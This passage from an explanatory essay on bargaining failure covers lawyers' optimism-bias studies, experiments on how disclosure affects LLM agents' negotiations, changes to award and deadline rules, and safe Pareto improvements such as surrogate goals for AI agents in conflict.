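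The experiment may exaggerate how well the exercise works. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, quote a fuller version of the instructions, which also told participants that plaintiffs' figures were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Some participants may simply have corrected for that difference.

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 law students, after removing a sentence that they considered too suggestive. They raised the dollar amounts in the case by half and separated two questions, what the judge would award and what settlement would be fair:

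| Gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers | No list | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The exercise removed the bias in predictions, which was only marginally significant to begin with, but barely changed the disagreement about fairness. This disagreement matters because, in an early study of the same case, differences over fairness predicted failed negotiations better than differences in forecasts did. Stark and Milyavsky suggest that asking people to see the dispute from the other side might work better for fairness, but they didn't test this or study whether the students settled.

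Other experiments suggest that the bias is hard to remove. *Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023) found that advisers to claimants predicted awards 69% higher than advisers to defendants did. Warning them about the bias, having them consider the other side's perspective and having them rethink their first estimate all reduced the gap but didn't close it. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2024) found that law students became biased within 40 minutes of being assigned a side. Their bias didn't change when they were reminded that a prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy.

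In the survey of 481 American lawyers with cases set for trial, some had to give reasons why they might fall short of their goals before they stated their confidence. These lawyers were no less confident than the others. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the researchers thought that lawyers may resist such exercises because they have more invested in real cases.

AI agents may be easier to correct, but when Prasad and Nguyen told models that their chance of winning a debate was 50%, the effect wore off. The effect also varied by model, with average opening forecasts ranging from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini. A developer who relies on such an instruction should check its effect on each model and repeat it during the negotiation.

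If only one party corrects its forecast, that party will usually get a smaller share. In the earlier example of a long negotiation where each party expects to make 70% of the offers, a party that lowers its estimate to 50% and lets the other know can expect 42% of the surplus instead of 51%. A mediator should therefore have both sides do the exercise at the same time and not reveal one side's new forecast before the other has finished.

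### Tests and trial runs

A trial run or shared test can help when the parties disagree about facts they can measure. For example, two agents that each claim to be better at a task could both attempt a sample of it. But until the test takes place, a party that expects to do well has a reason to wait for the result instead of settling.

The two parties who each expect to make 70% of the offers would settle at once. A mediator could delay this by announcing that they will take a test before the next round and that the winner will make every later offer. If each party thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.63 of the surplus from waiting. Together they want 1.26, more than there is to divide, so they refuse to settle and lose 10% of the surplus.

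Babcock and colleagues describe a similar problem with compulsory arbitration, which may keep litigants in a dispute because they hope for a favourable ruling. They cite studies of a New Jersey programme that sent car-accident lawsuits to arbitration. The cases that went through arbitration would probably have settled anyway, and the programme had no appreciable effect on settlement rates or legal costs.

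The parties can avoid most of this loss by running the test quickly, before they start to bargain. If the test must take longer, they can sign a contingent contract, with terms that depend on the result, and start work in the meantime.

### Disclosing what the parties know

When a negotiation stalls because of private information, the obvious remedy is to reveal it. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, mostly by having copies of the same model deal with one another. The models traded resources, bargained over a price and took part in auctions. Under partial disclosure, they learned, for example, how the other side ranked the resources or whether a profitable deal existed. Under full disclosure, they learned the other side's exact values or costs.

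| Setting and measure | Model | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Trading two resources, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading two resources, share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining with four messages, deals reached | GPT-5.1 | 70% | 93.3% |
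| Bargaining with six messages, deals reached | Grok 4.7 | 80% | 100% |

The auctions had three buyers and three sellers, each of whom named one price. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and a pair traded if the buyer offered at least what the seller asked. With full disclosure, the pairings still allowed Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to get over 99% of the possible gains. But with every model, sellers asked for more above their costs, and with all but one, buyers offered less. Many pairs therefore failed to trade even though both sides would have gained, and they could not make another offer. Full disclosure caused these failures by encouraging each side to ask for too much, which is the opposite of what a mediator would want.

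In bargaining, disclosure sometimes led to more deals but less equal ones. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from close to 0, if one side took almost all the gains, to 1, if the two sides shared them equally. The average score for GPT-5.1's four-message deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24 with disclosure. When the limit was two messages, one side made a single offer and the other could only accept or refuse. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1's sellers got 97.3% of the gains when they made that offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. These splits are close to what bargaining theory predicts for the last round.

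GPT-5.1 also tended to hold out until the last offer, which resembles the deadline effect. In negotiations with six messages, the fifth was the last chance to propose a price. Under full disclosure, 56.7% of its negotiations reached that offer, compared with 16.7% under partial disclosure. In 76.5% of the full-disclosure negotiations that got that far, it demanded more than in its previous offer.

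Full disclosure was more useful when good deals were hard to find. With ten resources to trade instead of two, it improved the results of nine of the ten models and barely changed those of the tenth. When a mediator knew the exact values and proposed deals that both sides could accept or refuse, the results were nearly optimal. In direct negotiations over the same resources, partial disclosure worked better than full disclosure. The parties may therefore do best by giving their private facts to a mediator they trust rather than to each other.

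Erdogan and colleagues disclosed values and costs, but not the models' estimates of their power. The experiment therefore tests a remedy for private information and doesn't show what happens when optimistic negotiators reveal their forecasts.

### Changing the rules of the negotiation

If the parties are waiting for a deadline because they disagree about who will make the last offer, moving the deadline later can help. Even one extra round can be enough for two parties to settle at once. But with three or more very optimistic parties, an extra round can also bring the delay back. Taking away each party's veto makes delay less likely but may leave someone out of the deal.

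A mediator who can't move the deadline could reduce what the last proposer gains. Suppose the parties will get fixed shares adding up to D, instead of nothing, if they fail to agree. The last proposer can then claim only the remaining 1 − D for itself on top of its own fixed share, so the perceived pie in the last round is

1 + y(1 − D).

Suppose each of two parties expects to be the last proposer with a probability of 70%, and δ is 0.9. When D is zero, the values they place on the last round today add up to 1.26, which is more than the 1 they have to divide. If each will get 0.4 without a deal, D is 0.8 and the total falls to 0.97, so they can settle one round earlier. These fixed shares have to be acceptable to everyone, since a party that likes its own too much has little reason to compromise.

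More frequent offers address a different problem, which is that the proposer gains too much when refusing an offer means a long wait. The experiment by Erdogan and colleagues gives some support for this approach. Under full disclosure, raising the limit from two messages to six increased the average equality score from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol's deals and from 0.24 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5's. Grok 4.7's deals still strongly favored whoever started. Frequent offers help less when power lasts a long time or when the parties are waiting for outside events.

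The rule a judge or arbitrator uses can also increase the effect of optimism. In 2007, Andreoni and Madoff compared winner-take-all verdicts with awards proportional to the strength of the case. In Yildiz's version of their argument, the judge forms a probability π that the defendant is liable. Under winner-take-all, the plaintiff gets the full claim if π is above one-half and nothing otherwise. Under the proportional rule, the plaintiff gets π times the claim.

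Suppose both sides in the $100,000 lawsuit know that π will be either 0.4 or 0.6, and the plaintiff gives the higher value a 70% chance while the defendant gives it 40%. With trial costs of $10,000 each, the two rules lead to different results:

| | Winner-take-all | Proportional award |
|---|---|---|
| Award the plaintiff expects | $70,000 | $54,000 |
| Award the defendant expects | $40,000 | $48,000 |
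| Least the plaintiff accepts | $60,000 | $44,000 |
| Most the defendant pays | $50,000 | $58,000 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes |

The parties disagree as much about the judge as before, but less money depends on the disagreement. In general, if the plaintiff considers every value of π above one-half more likely than the defendant does, and every value below one-half less likely, then

E₁[π] − E₂[π] ≤ p₁ − p₂.

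The left side is the gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's expected values of π, and the right side is the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. When π rises from just below one-half to just above it, a winner-take-all award jumps from nothing to the full claim, while a proportional award hardly changes. Any optimism that prevents a deal under the proportional rule therefore also prevents one under winner-take-all. Andreoni and Madoff found experimental support for this conclusion.

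The two agents waiting for the benchmark could use the same remedy. If they will divide the surplus in proportion to their scores, and the winner's share is likely to be about 55%, each expects to get 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53 of it. That is worth 0.477 today, which is less than half, so they can settle on an equal split without waiting for the result.

Proportional awards also have drawbacks. Winner-take-all verdicts are riskier, which encourages risk-averse parties to settle. If both sides already agree that a case is a toss-up, a proportional rule removes much of that incentive, and the parties have no excess optimism for it to reduce. The rule also gives people with weak claims more reason to sue, because someone whose case has a π of 0.3 would get 30% of the claim instead of nothing.

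### Making failure less costly

Sometimes no remedy will produce a deal, but the parties can still reduce the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies catastrophic conflicts between powerful AI systems, promotes what Oesterheld and Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. The agents make conflict less harmful but commit to bargaining as if it were still as harmful as before.

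Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant who would otherwise go to trial hire a retired judge to give a binding ruling. The ruling costs each of them $1,000, whereas a trial would cost each $10,000. If the retired judge is as likely as the court to favour each side, each saves $9,000, whatever they believe about their chances. They don't have to agree on who is stronger or what would be fair.

The danger is that people fight more readily when fighting is cheap, as Thompson argued about lawsuits that AI makes cheaper. The parties in that example, who put the plaintiff's chances at 55% and 40%, would settle if a trial cost them $10,000 each. If a ruling costs them $1,000 each, they will pay for the ruling. To prevent this, they would have to keep bargaining as if a ruling cost $10,000 each, which is hard for people to promise credibly.

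AI agents might be able to make such commitments, for example by deploying a subagent with instructions that others can inspect. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two methods. An agent can adopt a surrogate goal, which means it comes to care about something harmless and will concede as much to protect it as to protect what it really values. Others can then threaten the harmless thing instead, and carrying out the threat does little real damage. An agent can also use a renegotiation program, which first bargains as the agent would have anyway. If this leads to conflict, the program proposes a less destructive outcome and accepts it if the other agent's program proposes the same one.

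For example, two agents might demand 50% and 80% of the influence over a successor system. Without renegotiation, these demands would lead one of them to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fight for control, but neither uses the device. Renegotiation suits agents that have locked in incompatible demands or follow different ideas of fairness, because it limits what they lose when they disagree, though it doesn't make them more likely to agree.

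The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses several doubts about the idea. Many improvements may be possible, and agents that choose different ones may still end up in the worst conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent would choose a compatible improvement, but the Center wants to relax or better understand some of the assumptions behind this result. An agent may also raise its original demands because it expects failure to be less harmful, so others may refuse to take part unless they can rule this out. And an improvement on the agents' default behaviour isn't necessarily their best option, so it is not obvious why they would choose it.

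Agents or their developers could also rule out these methods by accident. For good safety reasons, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and so prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve one. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these questions, so it doesn't assume that more capable systems will solve them in time.

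Reducing the loss from delay has a similar drawback to making trials cheaper, because it can make the parties wait longer to settle. A union and a firm might keep the old contract in force while they talk, so that they lose 1% of the remaining surplus per round instead of 10%. If each expects to make 70% of the offers and they have four rounds, they still wait for the last round, but they lose only 3% of the surplus instead of 27%. With 34 rounds, however, they would settle at once if they lost 10% per round, but at 1% they wait for the last round and lose 28%.
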